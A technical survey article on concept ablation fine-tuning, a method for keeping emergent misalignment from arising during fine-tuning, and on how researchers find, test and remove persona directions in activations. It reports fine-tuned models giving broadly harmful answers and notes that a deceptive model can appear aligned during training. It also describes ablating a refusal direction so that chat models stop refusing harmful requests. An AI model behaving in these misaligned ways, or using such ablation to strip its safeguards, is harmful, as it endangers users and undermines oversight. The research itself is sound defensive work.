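# Concept ablation fine-tuning: removing unwanted concepts from a language model's activations while it is trained

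## What the method does and the problem it was made for

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) is a way of controlling what a large language model learns during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights, or internal parameters, of an already trained model using a smaller set of examples of some task. As the model reads and writes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and some patterns in them correspond to recognisable concepts, such as a person's gender or the harmfulness of a request. CAFT removes chosen patterns throughout fine-tuning, so the model has to learn the task without them. Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced the method under this name in July 2025.

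Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) addresses the problem that training examples rarely settle what a model should do on other inputs. Suppose a developer wants a program that reads short biographies and tells professors from nurses, but every professor in the training set is a man and every nurse a woman. The program could get every example right by reading the job descriptions or by looking only for "he" and "she", and its training score would not show which it had learned. Adding female professors and male nurses would help, but developers do not always have such examples, and sometimes they do not know which ones they need. *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation* (Casademunt, Juang and colleagues, 2025), a workshop paper that preceded CAFT, warns that a deceptive model may look just like an aligned one (a model that behaves as its developers intend) throughout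 training and then fail catastrophically in use.

### Emergent misalignment

The best-studied case comes from Jan Betley and colleagues, who in 2025 fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security hole. *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) describes the flaws as things like overly permissive file settings, which no comment in the code disclosed. *Nature* published a version of the study in January 2026. According to Nature Asia's Japanese press summary, *人工知能* (2026), the fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time and gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, where the original model gave none. Among other things, it recommended that AI enslave humanity. Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment,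 meaning broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data.

A model can fit those 6,000 examples in two ways. It can learn the narrow task of writing insecure code when someone asks for code, or it can become an assistant that harms its users generally. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same general harmfulness in models trained on incorrect advice in eight other domains, including health, law and car maintenance. When a user needed money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

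Betley and colleagues also ran a control in which they kept the vulnerable code but changed the user's request to ask for it as teaching material. The broad misalignment largely disappeared on their tests. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, stresses that the model's responses are identical in the two datasets, so the difference must come from what the request implies about the answer. This is the main reason to think that the model learns something beyond the code itself, and that a method might prevent it from learning this while still letting it learn to write the code.

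Framing the code as teaching material matters, but probably by less than the original control suggests, and perhaps not in every model. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found significant misalignment in GPT-4.1 trained on the teaching version when the test prompts carried cues from the training prompts. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, compared the two datasets on a 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and did not find the expected order. The model gave 1.8 to 5.2% misaligned answers after training on insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0% after training on the teaching version. In the very first training step, the insecure-code data did push the model harder towards misaligned answers than the same code framed as teaching material, but the difference was only about 7% of the push that both datasets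 shared.

Researchers also disagree about what the fine-tuning does inside the model, which matters for CAFT. Giordani thinks the training erodes earlier alignment, citing as evidence that the insecure model and the raw pretrained model assign similarly high probability to a murderous answer that the aligned model suppresses. If erosion were the full explanation, there would be no added concept for CAFT to remove. Wang and colleagues argue that the training strengthens a "misaligned persona" the model already contained, a representation of the sort of character who gives such answers. They repeated the fine-tuning on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary one, which counts against the view that lost safety training explains the effect. That version had still had other training as an assistant, so the result doesn't rule out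 erosion. Drake and Eberstadt found both processes in the same models. The erosion was large but also occurred after harmless fine-tuning, whereas movement towards the persona was specific to the misaligned models.

### How researchers score it

Researchers usually measure broad misalignment by asking the fine-tuned model open-ended questions unrelated to its training data. A second language model, the judge, scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and again for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold keeps gibberish from being counted as misaligned. The broad misalignment rate is the share of answers that meet both conditions.

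These rates are hard to compare across papers because they depend on the questions, the denominator and the judge. Nadaf notes that Betley and colleagues got 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 that they had fixed in advance. When Drake and Eberstadt reran the original recipe on a coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, the rate was 6.6% counting only coherent answers and 4.8% counting all of them. Wang and colleagues used 44 questions and a stricter grader, under which a wish for more power does not count as misaligned unless the answer is also malicious or promotes something illegal or unethical. Nadaf's judge used only about ten distinct alignment scores, so a cut-off at 30 mostly measured how often it picked one particular number. A rate of 5% in one paper and 10% in another may therefore reflect no difference between the models. The meaningful comparison is between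 a treated and an untreated model scored with the same questions, judge and denominator.

### Directions, projection and two ways of training

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector for each one. Every layer of the network reads that vector, computes two updates (one draws on other tokens, the other works on the token alone) and adds them back. In the notation of Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, with a and m for the two updates at layer l:

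h⁽ˡ⁾ = h⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ˡ⁾ + m⁽ˡ⁾

This running sum is the residual stream. In the model that Nadaf studied it is 5,120 numbers wide and passes through 48 layers.

Many researchers hold that models represent concepts as directions in this space. A direction is a vector r̂ of length one, and the product r̂ · x measures how much of the concept an activation x contains. Projecting the direction out, also called ablating it, sets that amount to zero and leaves everything at right angles to it untouched:

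x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

In two dimensions, take r̂ = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 1). Their dot product is 2, so the projection subtracts (1.2, 1.6) from x and leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose dot product with r̂ is zero. The same operation can remove several directions at once by projecting out the subspace they span. Some versions set the component along a direction to a fixed value instead of zero. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so a later layer can write a deleted direction back in. Some researchers therefore repeat the projection at every layer.

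Fine-tuning comes in two main forms. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to each weight matrix, the product of two thin matrices. For a square matrix 5,120 wide, an addition of rank 32 has about 330,000 trainable numbers, against 26 million in the matrix itself. The choice between the two forms can greatly affect how much emergent misalignment appears. On the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B, Drake and Eberstadt measured 3.4% misaligned answers after low-rank LoRA training on insecure code, and 0.3% after full fine-tuning on the same data.

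### The method

In CAFT, the developer first looks for directions in the activations that represent the concept the model should not use, such as gender in the biographies or malice in the insecure code. The developer then fine-tunes on the unchanged data while projecting those directions out of the activations every time the model processes an example, so training adjusts the weights of a model that cannot use the concept. After training, the developer switches off the projection, which leaves an ordinary model, and tests whether it has learned the narrow task and how it behaves on everything else. Drake and Eberstadt report that the directions in the 2025 paper were found with principal component analysis, which picks out the directions along which activations vary most, and with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break activations into many features of which only a few are active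 at a time. They also report that CAFT cut the misalignment from insecure code roughly tenfold on one model.

### Where it came from

The projection is older than the method. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) used it to remove gender from word vectors. They trained a linear classifier to predict gender, projected out the direction it used, trained another classifier on what was left, and repeated this for 35 rounds. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, no better than chance, but a small neural network could still predict gender with 85% accuracy.

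Later work simplified the linear part of this and explained why it can work. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reported that a single projection, along the difference between the two groups' average vectors, did about as well as the repeated rounds. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every group has the same average vector, so making the averages equal is enough. Their formula does this with the smallest possible average change to the data, and they applied it layer by layer through whole language models without retraining. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that plain projection is equivalent to this optimum if the activations have zero mean and vary equally and independently in all directions. Real activations may not meet these conditions. Yu and colleagues found that activations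 from harmless prompts are not near zero along the direction they studied, and that zeroing that component hurt the model. Plain projection may therefore change the activations more than necessary. These proofs also cover only linear classifiers, while the rest of a language model processes the activations nonlinearly.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues then used the same operation to change behaviour. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), they projected one direction out of the activations of each of 13 chat models as it answered, and the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) later found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, so one concept may not correspond to one direction. Marks and colleagues, in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), introduced SHIFT, a procedure that uses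 human judgement. As described in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024), a person looks through the sparse-autoencoder features that a trained profession classifier relies on and sets the ones about gender to zero.

These methods all edit a model that has already been trained, though two are partial exceptions. Ravfogel and colleagues refitted the last layer of a classifier on projected vectors, and *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) uses for comparison a variant of SHIFT that retrains a linear classifier after the deletion. In both cases, the underlying network doesn't change and the deletion still applies when the classifier is used.

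In their workshop paper, Casademunt and colleagues moved the deletion into fine-tuning, ablating sparse-autoencoder features for unwanted concepts while the language model trained. They reported success on a gender-bias task and in most settings of a second, artificial task. The deletion is temporary and has a new purpose, which is to change which of several solutions the weights end up encoding. Earlier erasure was used to keep a finished model from using a concept.

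Yu and colleagues had already ablated a direction during training in 2024, to make refusals harder to defeat. Many attacks that get a model to answer harmful requests work by suppressing its refusal direction, so the researchers trained models to refuse with that direction removed. The models learned to recognise harmful requests by other means and became much more resistant to attack.

That success raises some doubt about CAFT, because it shows that a model can learn a behaviour well even with the behaviour's most obvious direction removed. The likeliest reason to expect a different result from CAFT is the training data. Yu and colleagues' examples could be fitted only by refusing, so training continued to change the model until it found another way to refuse. A model can learn to write insecure code without becoming malicious towards users. Malice is at most one convenient way of fitting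 the examples, and with its direction removed the model may fit them another way. By the same reasoning, CAFT should be weakest where the data cannot be fitted without the unwanted concept, since training would then favour rebuilding it elsewhere in the model.

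## Finding the directions to remove

CAFT deletes whatever lies along the chosen directions during training, so they should capture the unwanted concept and little else. Researchers find these directions using principal component analysis, sparse autoencoders, differences between average activations, or changes to the instructions given to a model before fine-tuning.

### Principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) ranks directions by how widely the activations spread along them, each at right angles to the earlier ones. The leading component is the unit vector v that maximises vᵀCv, where C is the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how their coordinates vary together. In CAFT, according to Nadaf, the components come from a contrast between the original model and a finished misaligned fine-tune, so they describe the main ways the two models' activations differ.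 Finding them doesn't require labelling answers as good or bad.

The developer must choose which text to run the two models on. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) suggests that this choice may not be critical. It compared activations before and after narrow fine-tuning and found that the changes on training prompts and on unrelated evaluation prompts occupied moderately to highly overlapping subspaces.

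PCA's main weakness is that the largest changes may not be the relevant ones. Suppose fine-tuning changes two activations by (1, 3) and (1, −3). Both changes include a shift of 1 along the first axis, but PCA picks the second axis, where the changes are larger but average to zero. Some versions make this worse by subtracting the mean first. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes a version that takes pairs of examples, one with a concept and one without, subtracts one activation from the other, centres these differences and keeps the first component. If the subtraction always runs in the same order, centring removes the change that all the pairs share. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering models, offers a variant that centres each pair on its own midpoint, which keeps the shared change.

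*Skin-Deep* (2026) tackles a related problem, that some directions have a large spread in every version of a model. Its contrastive form of PCA compares an aligned model with its base model and looks for the direction that maximises

vᵀ(C_aligned − αC_base)v

where a larger α penalises directions that already had a large spread in the base model.

PCA also does not determine the sign of a component, since v and −v fit the data equally well. The sign matters for steering, but not for CAFT, because projecting out v and projecting out −v are the same operation.

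### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a very long dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Each dᵢ is a fixed direction, fᵢ(x) is how strongly it is present in x, and b is a constant. Ideally, each entry, called a latent or a feature, represents one recognisable concept. The ablation can then remove the directions dᵢ of the unwanted features.

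The difficulty is finding those features among so many. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, worked with four open models whose published dictionaries held 131,000 to 262,000 features each. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on subtly harmful answers in a domain such as medicine, and another copy on good answers in the same domain. They then ran both copies on 44 prompts designed to elicit misaligned behaviour, averaged each feature's strength over tokens and prompts, and subtracted:

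Δᵢ = Zᵢ(misaligned) − Zᵢ(aligned)

Comparing two fine-tuned copies with each other, rather than one with the original, cancels out the changes that come just from training on medical text. Only 7 to 27% of features shifted at all, and a small fraction of those accounted for most of the change. In each domain, the researchers kept the 200 features that increased most and the 200 that decreased most.

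This requires a sparse autoencoder trained for the model and layer. The ranking is also a poor guide by itself, because most of the top 200 features were unrelated to alignment and tracked things like conversation structure, and the size of a feature's shift did not correlate with its effect on behaviour.

### Differences between average activations

If a developer has examples of misaligned and aligned answers, the simplest method is to average the activations over each group and subtract:

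v = mean(misaligned) − mean(aligned)

Drake and Eberstadt found their persona direction this way, using answers that a judge model had scored. Projecting out v makes the two averages equal. A linear classifier can then no longer tell the groups apart, by a theorem of Belrose and colleagues, at least at that layer and on those examples. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* notes that the simpler mean difference often recovers a concept's direction better than PCA does. Researchers use the same formula for different traits, including a liking for a particular animal.

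The method needs a model that gives enough misaligned answers to use as examples. Drake and Eberstadt had between 38 and 177 for each training dataset. That was enough to estimate the direction reliably for any one model, with a split-half reliability of about 0.98, where 1 means that estimates from two halves of the data agree perfectly. The direction varied more between training runs. When they repeated the insecure-code fine-tuning with new random seeds, the cosines between directions from different runs were only 0.75 to 0.84. (The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) One retrained model gave only one misaligned answer among 251 coherent answers in prose, so they could not estimate a direction for it.

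A mean difference also includes any other difference between the two groups of answers, such as topic, length or tone. Zhao, Wu and colleagues, in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, try to reduce this noise by reconstructing the activations with a sparse autoencoder and boosting the features that best separate the two groups. This improved steering success rates by 4 to 16%. They did not test ablation during training, but the same noise should matter there, since ablation would delete it along with the concept.

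### Changing who the model thinks is speaking

It may be possible to find the directions before any harmful training. Drake and Eberstadt could read their persona direction in the base model, before instruction training. A classifier based on it reached an AUC of about 0.89 (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). If the model already represents the concept, the right prompts might be enough to expose it.

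One way to find these directions is to have the model play different characters. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) averages the activations over the answers the model gives as each character, subtracts the average over all characters, and runs PCA on the differences. But a deceptive character and an honest one write different things, so the resulting vectors reflect the content of the answers as well as the character.

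Nadaf avoids this by keeping the text fixed, in a procedure called contrastive teacher forcing:

1. The untouched model answers a question under a neutral system prompt, which is the block of instructions that precedes a conversation.
2. The model reads that same answer again behind a system prompt that presents the speaker as, for example, "a writer who gives dangerously reckless and harmful guidance". It then reads the answer once more behind a prompt that presents a careful and helpful writer.
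3. At each layer, the researcher averages the activations over the tokens of the answer and subtracts the cautious reading from the reckless one.

In teacher forcing, the researcher supplies the tokens instead of letting the model choose them. The tokens are identical in both readings, so the difference cannot come from the answer's content. Nadaf did this for 12 questions in each of four domains (medicine, finance, sports and code) and at 24 layers, which gave 288 difference vectors per domain. He reduced each set to its four leading singular vectors. This is equivalent to PCA without subtracting the mean, so it keeps the change that all the pairs share. The four vectors span a four-dimensional (rank-4) subspace for each domain.

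The method's main weakness is that it captures how the model represents a description of a reckless speaker, which may differ from what the model uses when fine-tuning makes it reckless. Only an intervention can show whether they differ. The two system prompts also differ in wording, and sometimes in length, which may affect the activations.

Only the two methods described here that rely on prompts work on a model that has not yet had the harmful fine-tuning. For the others, the developer must do that fine-tuning once, extract the directions, and start again from the original model. Of these, PCA and sparse autoencoders need no examples of misaligned answers, but the mean difference as Drake and Eberstadt use it does. Training the model first adds one training run, or two if the developer follows Vetter and colleagues and also trains a benign copy, but comparing a model before and after training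 can reveal a concept that nobody expected. Contrastive teacher forcing requires the developer to describe the unwanted concept in advance, which is easy for emergent misalignment now that it is well known, but may not be for the next problem of this kind.

### Deciding what a direction means

PCA and sparse autoencoders return many unlabeled candidate directions. To interpret one, a person or a language model reads the passages on which it is strongest and guesses what they have in common. For a principal component, the reader should check both extremes. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), which used PCA among other methods to extract features from text, points out that the positive and negative ends of a component often represent distinct concepts. Projecting out a component removes both ends, so one with malice at one end and something useful at the other would be a bad choice.

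Nadaf reports that when Casademunt and colleagues removed the leading principal components without interpreting them, the misalignment went away, but the model also failed to learn the intended task. Most of CAFT's selectivity therefore seems to come from the person choosing the components.

Vetter and colleagues measured how much such judgement helps in choosing sparse-autoencoder features. They took explanations of the features from Neuronpedia, a public database, or had GPT-5-mini write them from the passages that activated each feature most. They then picked about 30 features per model by hand from the top 200, favouring ones about jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions), toxicity, manipulation or sarcasm, and ones that ranked highly in several domains. They added each feature's direction to the activations of an aligned model and scored the model's answers. As a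 baseline, they did the same with 50 features drawn at random from the same 200.

| Model | Hand-picked features | Random features from the same pool |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.22% | 0.06% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.28% | 0.20% |

The figures are average misalignment rates at each feature's best steering strength, with no more than 10% of answers incoherent. Reading the explanations helped, but only about 20% of the hand-picked features produced misalignment. A few features had effects far above the average. In Gemma 3 27B, a single feature associated with requests for an "evil" or uncensored assistant produced 62% misaligned answers, compared with at most 35% from fine-tuning on harmful data.

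A direction that causes misalignment when added to a model's activations may not prevent it when removed, and CAFT relies on removal. In the same experiments, the features that most strongly induced misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not reliably reduce it when the researchers subtracted them from misaligned models. A developer who wants to test candidate directions before a long training run should therefore test removing them as well as adding them.

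Directions that come from a deliberate contrast already have a label, but the label may be wrong or incomplete. Nadaf worried that his persona subspace might instead represent a writing style, so he built style and topic subspaces with the same procedure, using contrasts such as formal against casual. He then combined the four domains of each kind into a shared core of eight dimensions and measured how much the cores overlapped. The persona core had an overlap of 0.182 with the style core and 0.097 with the topic core, both under the limit of 0.30 he had set beforehand. Chance would give about 0.0016, so the persona core contains some style, which an ablation would also remove. The directions he used for interventions also had a mean cosine of 0.565 with the direction for the model's ordinary assistant character, so removing them may damage that character too. The best evidence that they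 concern misalignment is that adding them to the untouched model raised its misalignment rate from 0 to 45.4% as the dose increased, while a random vector of the same length had no effect.

### Which layers, and how many directions

Published work mostly favours the network's middle layers. Vetter and colleagues examined two or three layers in each model. All the features that induced misalignment came from a layer near the middle, such as layer 20 of 42 in Gemma 2 and layer 31 of 62 in Gemma 3. Features mostly tracked the form of the prompt in earlier layers and the form of the output in later ones.

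Another approach is to choose the layer empirically. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) computes a mean difference at every layer and keeps the layer that best separates misaligned from aligned responses. This takes little compute, but removing the direction at that layer may not change behaviour. Drake and Eberstadt chose a band of later layers, where their direction was most specific to emergent misalignment. In a model already fine-tuned on bad medical advice, projecting the direction out of that band as the model answered cut misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8% without a loss of coherence. Projecting it out of every layer cut misalignment to 3.1% but made the answers less coherent.

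Choosing the number of directions involves the same trade-off, since each extra one may catch more of the concept but will also delete more of everything else. Drake and Eberstadt removed a single direction in their training experiment. Nadaf used up to four at each of layers 18, 24 and 30. He chose four in advance to keep his persona, style and topic subspaces comparable, and did not search for the best value. Four was probably more than he needed, because the persona differences had a stable rank between 2.01 and 2.33. Stable rank is the total squared size of the differences divided by the part along their leading direction, so most of the variation lay in two or three directions.

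Nadaf also checked that the model's activations had a noticeable component along the chosen directions, because removing a very small component would have little effect. This check is sensible for any candidate directions. The usual random control may be too weak for the same reason. A random subspace of rank 4 has as many dimensions as the persona subspace, but it may carry much less of the activation, so removing it may be a milder intervention.

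### Whether one set of directions serves every case

If all emergent misalignment ran through the same few directions, a developer could find them once and remove them in every later fine-tuning run. Anna Soligo and colleagues made a strong case in 2025 that they do. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), they reported that models trained on different datasets yield directions with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8.

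Nadaf's results point the same way. To compare two domains, he takes the four directions that span each subspace as the columns of matrices U_a and U_b and computes

overlap = ¼ ‖U_aᵀU_b‖²

which is the average squared cosine of the angles between the subspaces. It is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are at right angles, and 4/5,120, or 0.00078, on average for random subspaces. His four domains had a mean overlap of 0.513, and all six pairs fell between 0.479 and 0.545. He also compared three separately trained models, fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice. The shifts in their activations had a similarity of 0.90, against 0.11 for random adapters.

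Drake and Eberstadt studied misalignment from the same four kinds of data and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. After a correction called whitening, the directions for code and medicine had a cosine similarity of 0.27, and the other five pairs had similarities between 0.03 and 0.12. All six exceeded the value for an unrelated concept but were far below the 0.75 to 0.84 the researchers got by retraining on the same data.

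Whitening explains part of the gap. Activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so two unrelated differences can look alike because both have large components in the high-variance directions. Whitening rescales the space so that the spread is equal in every direction before the angle is measured. For example, suppose activations typically vary by 10 along the first axis and by 1 along the second. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but rescaling turns them into (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles. In Drake and Eberstadt's data, whitening reduced the cosine between the financial and sports directions from 0.57 to 0.04. Nadaf did not whiten, so some of the overlap he found may come from shared high-variance directions.

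The two papers also compare different things, since Drake and Eberstadt compare single directions and Nadaf compares four-dimensional subspaces. Two directions can be at right angles, with a cosine of zero, and still lie in the same subspace. Medical and code misalignment could therefore use different directions within one shared subspace.

The extraction method probably matters most. Nadaf changes the description of the speaker in every domain, and his persona descriptions share a sentence frame, so some overlap between domains is expected. His style subspaces overlapped even more, at 0.801, which he explains by saying that formal and casual writing differ in much the same way in any domain. Drake and Eberstadt start from text that misaligned models wrote, so their directions also reflect the particular ways each dataset made its model go wrong. The figure of 0.90 also comes from trained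 models, but all three learned from harmful advice in the same format. Comparing them with random adapters cannot show how much of their similarity comes from the format. Comparing them with models trained on good advice would be more informative.

The models and training methods also differed. Nadaf studied a 14-billion-parameter model and LoRA adapters. Drake and Eberstadt studied a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family, and got their code direction from LoRA and the other three from full fine-tuning. They doubt that mixing methods produced the low cosines, because their closest pair, code and medicine, includes one direction from each method.

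Other work suggests that the format of the training data matters more than its subject. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* extracted directions from two 32-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5 and Olmo 3.1. Directions from advice and general chat data were similar, but their cosines with directions from code data were low and sometimes negative at every layer. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found a related pattern in behaviour. Misalignment carried over well from one domain to another when the task, such as tutoring, stayed the same, and much less well when the task changed. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found that models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice all came to favour the same misaligned answers in at least 49 of 50 answer pairs. The researchers had picked those pairs from the medical model's output, but the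 financial and sports models shifted about as much. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* found nearly perpendicular directions for different domains, but it studied misalignment caused by harmless data, which may work differently.

The most useful evidence for choosing directions comes from removing them. When Drake and Eberstadt projected the code direction out of their medical model, the misalignment remained, although code and medicine were their most similar pair. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, removing the code direction from an Olmo model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned, while removing the model's own direction helped. But Nadaf reports that Soligo and colleagues' direction removed 90% and 78% of the misalignment in models trained on other data and in other ways. A direction borrowed from another model can therefore work, but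 borrowing is risky when the new data have a different format.

A developer should therefore extract directions from the model they intend to train, using data in the format they intend to train on. If those data do not exist yet, a subspace drawn from several domains is safer than a single direction because it can cover several variants of the concept, though it will also delete more of the activations. In either case, the developer should test the candidates by removing them from a model that is already misaligned and comparing the result with the effect of removing a random subspace of the same size. A candidate that has only a modest effect in this test may still be useful. Removing Nadaf's subspace from a finished model eliminated only 36% of the misalignment, but removing it throughout training was much more effective. A good result does not guarantee success either, because a direction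 that captures the concept at the start of training may stop doing so as the weights change.

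## Removing the directions during training and how this changes what is learned

Once the developer has chosen the directions, CAFT fine-tunes the model as usual, except that at certain layers it removes the part of the activations along those directions before the next layer. This changes both the activations in later layers and the gradient, which determines how training adjusts each weight. Researchers disagree about which of these effects prevents misalignment, and the experiments so far suggest that it differs between models.

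### The training procedure

The developer puts the directions for a layer into a matrix V, one per column, and then does the following:

1. Make the columns orthonormal, so that each has length one and is at right angles to the others.
2. Run a batch of training examples through the model. At each chosen layer and token position, replace the activation h with h′ = (I − VVᵀ)h, where I is the identity matrix, and pass h′ to the next layer.
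3. Compute the loss, which measures how badly the model predicted the training answers.
4. Work backwards through the network, including the projection, to find how the loss depends on each trainable weight. This is backpropagation.
5. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss, and return to step 2 with the next batch until training ends.
6. Remove the projection and test the model without it.

Step 1 matters when the directions overlap, as those from a sparse autoencoder often do. Without it, if the same direction appeared twice in V, the formula would subtract its component twice, so a component of −1.8 would become 1.8 instead of zero.

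The projection adds little computation. Nadaf computes it as h − V(Vᵀh), which avoids building the large matrix VVᵀ. With four directions and an activation 5,120 numbers wide, this takes about 41,000 multiplications per token, compared with 26 million for one square weight matrix of that width. The projection has no strength setting to tune, unlike methods that add a penalty to the loss. Nadaf applied it at every token position and checked after the first training step that it had run. If the projection code fails without raising an error, the developer gets an ordinary fine-tuned model and may mistake it for a CAFT model.

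Later layers can write a deleted direction back in, so how much the projection removes depends on which layers it is applied to. Nadaf applies it at layers 18, 24 and 30. The model can't carry information along the deleted directions past those three points, but it may still use them between those layers and after layer 30.

### What the projection does to the gradient

Let P = I − VVᵀ, so that h′ = Ph, and let g be the gradient of the loss at h′, the vector of rates at which the loss changes with each coordinate of h′. By the chain rule, the gradient at h is Pᵀg, which equals Pg because P is symmetric. The projection that removes the directions from the activations in the forward pass therefore also removes them from the gradient in the backward pass.

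Take a single direction v = (0.6, 0.8) and an activation h = (1, −3). Their dot product is 0.6 − 2.4 = −1.8, so the projection gives

h′ = (1, −3) + 1.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.08, −1.56)

Now suppose the gradient at h′ is (2, 1). Its component along v is 2, and the projection turns it into

(2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

which has no component along v. Training moves against the gradient, so an unprojected gradient of (2, 1) would have pushed the earlier layers to produce less of v. With the projection in place, they get no push along v in either direction.

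The projection also affects how the weights after it change. If a row of weights w computes w · h′, its gradient is a multiple of h′, which is at right angles to v, so the update cannot change how strongly w responds to v. When the developer switches the projection off and the component along v returns, this row should respond to it as it did before fine-tuning. This may partly explain why the projection can be removed without bringing back the unwanted behaviour. This reasoning is exact only for simple gradient descent on all the weights, in a layer that reads the activation directly. Real models rescale activations before reading them, common optimisers adjust the step size for each weight separately, and LoRA builds its updates from a matrix with random starting values. All three let the response to v change somewhat.

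The protection is weaker for layers before the projection. These layers can read v and write the result along another direction, which the projection doesn't remove, so they can still learn to use the concept.

### Zero or the average

In the worked example, the activation started with a component of −1.8 along v. If v points towards misalignment, this activation pointed away from it, and setting the component to zero moved the activation 1.8 units towards misalignment. Adding the steering vector 1.8v would have had the same effect on that activation.

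Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) question the usual explanation of CAFT in an appendix to *Persona Vectors*. Their own method, preventative steering, adds the vector for an unwanted trait during training, so that training doesn't have to change the weights to produce that trait. They found that CAFT worked for evil and sycophancy, and noted that the original model's activations had negative components along those directions. Setting a negative component to zero raises it, so they suggest that CAFT amounted to preventative steering. If so, CAFT works in these cases by adding some of the concept during training, which is nearly the opposite of removing it.

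The effect of zeroing a misalignment direction depends on the model's component along it. An ordinary model may have a negative component and a misaligned model a positive one, in which case zeroing would push the ordinary model towards misalignment and the misaligned model away from it. A test on a model that training has already made misaligned therefore cannot show what zeroing does at the start of training, when the model is still well behaved.

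This may also explain why, in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, removing the insecure-code direction raised the medical Olmo model's misalignment from 4.48% to 15.28%. If that model had a negative component along the code direction, zeroing it would have pushed the model towards misalignment. Measuring the sign of the component would test this.

The usual alternative is to set the component to its average over some reference text, μ, instead of zero:

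h′ = h − (v · h)v + μv

If μ is −1.5 in the example, h′ becomes (1.18, −2.76). This is 0.3 units from the original activation, whereas zeroing moved it by 1.8. The gradient passed back is still (0.8, −0.6), because μ does not depend on h. Both versions remove differences between examples along v, but using the average keeps the activation closer to values the model normally works with.

*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that zeroing a direction may leave the activation at a point that means nothing to the model. In one model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, projecting out the refusal direction made the outputs nonsensical. The result from Yu and colleagues described earlier suggests that this can harm transformers too.

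Using the average also has drawbacks. The developer has to choose the reference text, and an average over misaligned answers would steer the model towards misalignment. The weights after the projection also receive a constant amount of v, so training can change how they respond to it. This change acts only as a fixed offset during training, but it remains when the component starts to vary again.

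CAFT's developers acknowledge that zero was an arbitrary choice. They note that any constant prevents the model from using the directions to tell examples apart, which is the method's purpose, but that the choice can affect the result by changing how much the model still has to learn.

### Separating changed activations from blocked gradients

Modern training software can treat part of a calculation as a constant during backpropagation. This makes it possible to change the activations without blocking the gradient, or to block the gradient without changing the activations. Writing sg( ) for a quantity that the software treats as constant, the two variants are

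changed activations only: h′ = h − sg(VVᵀh)

blocked gradient only: h′ = Ph + sg(VVᵀh)

The table applies them to the numbers from the worked example, with the gradient from the later layers fixed at (2, 1) for simplicity. In practice, this gradient would depend on the activations.

| Training | Activation passed on | Gradient passed back |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | (1, −3) | (2, 1) |
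| CAFT | (2.08, −1.56) | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Changed activations only | (2.08, −1.56) | (2, 1) |
| Blocked gradient only | (1, −3) | (0.8, −0.6) |

CAFT's developers ran these variants on a Qwen and a Mistral model, using directions found with PCA. In one model, changing only the activations worked nearly as well as full CAFT. In the other, it did not reduce misalignment, but blocking only the gradient produced most of CAFT's effect. The objection in *Persona Vectors* may therefore apply to some models, but it cannot explain all of CAFT's success.

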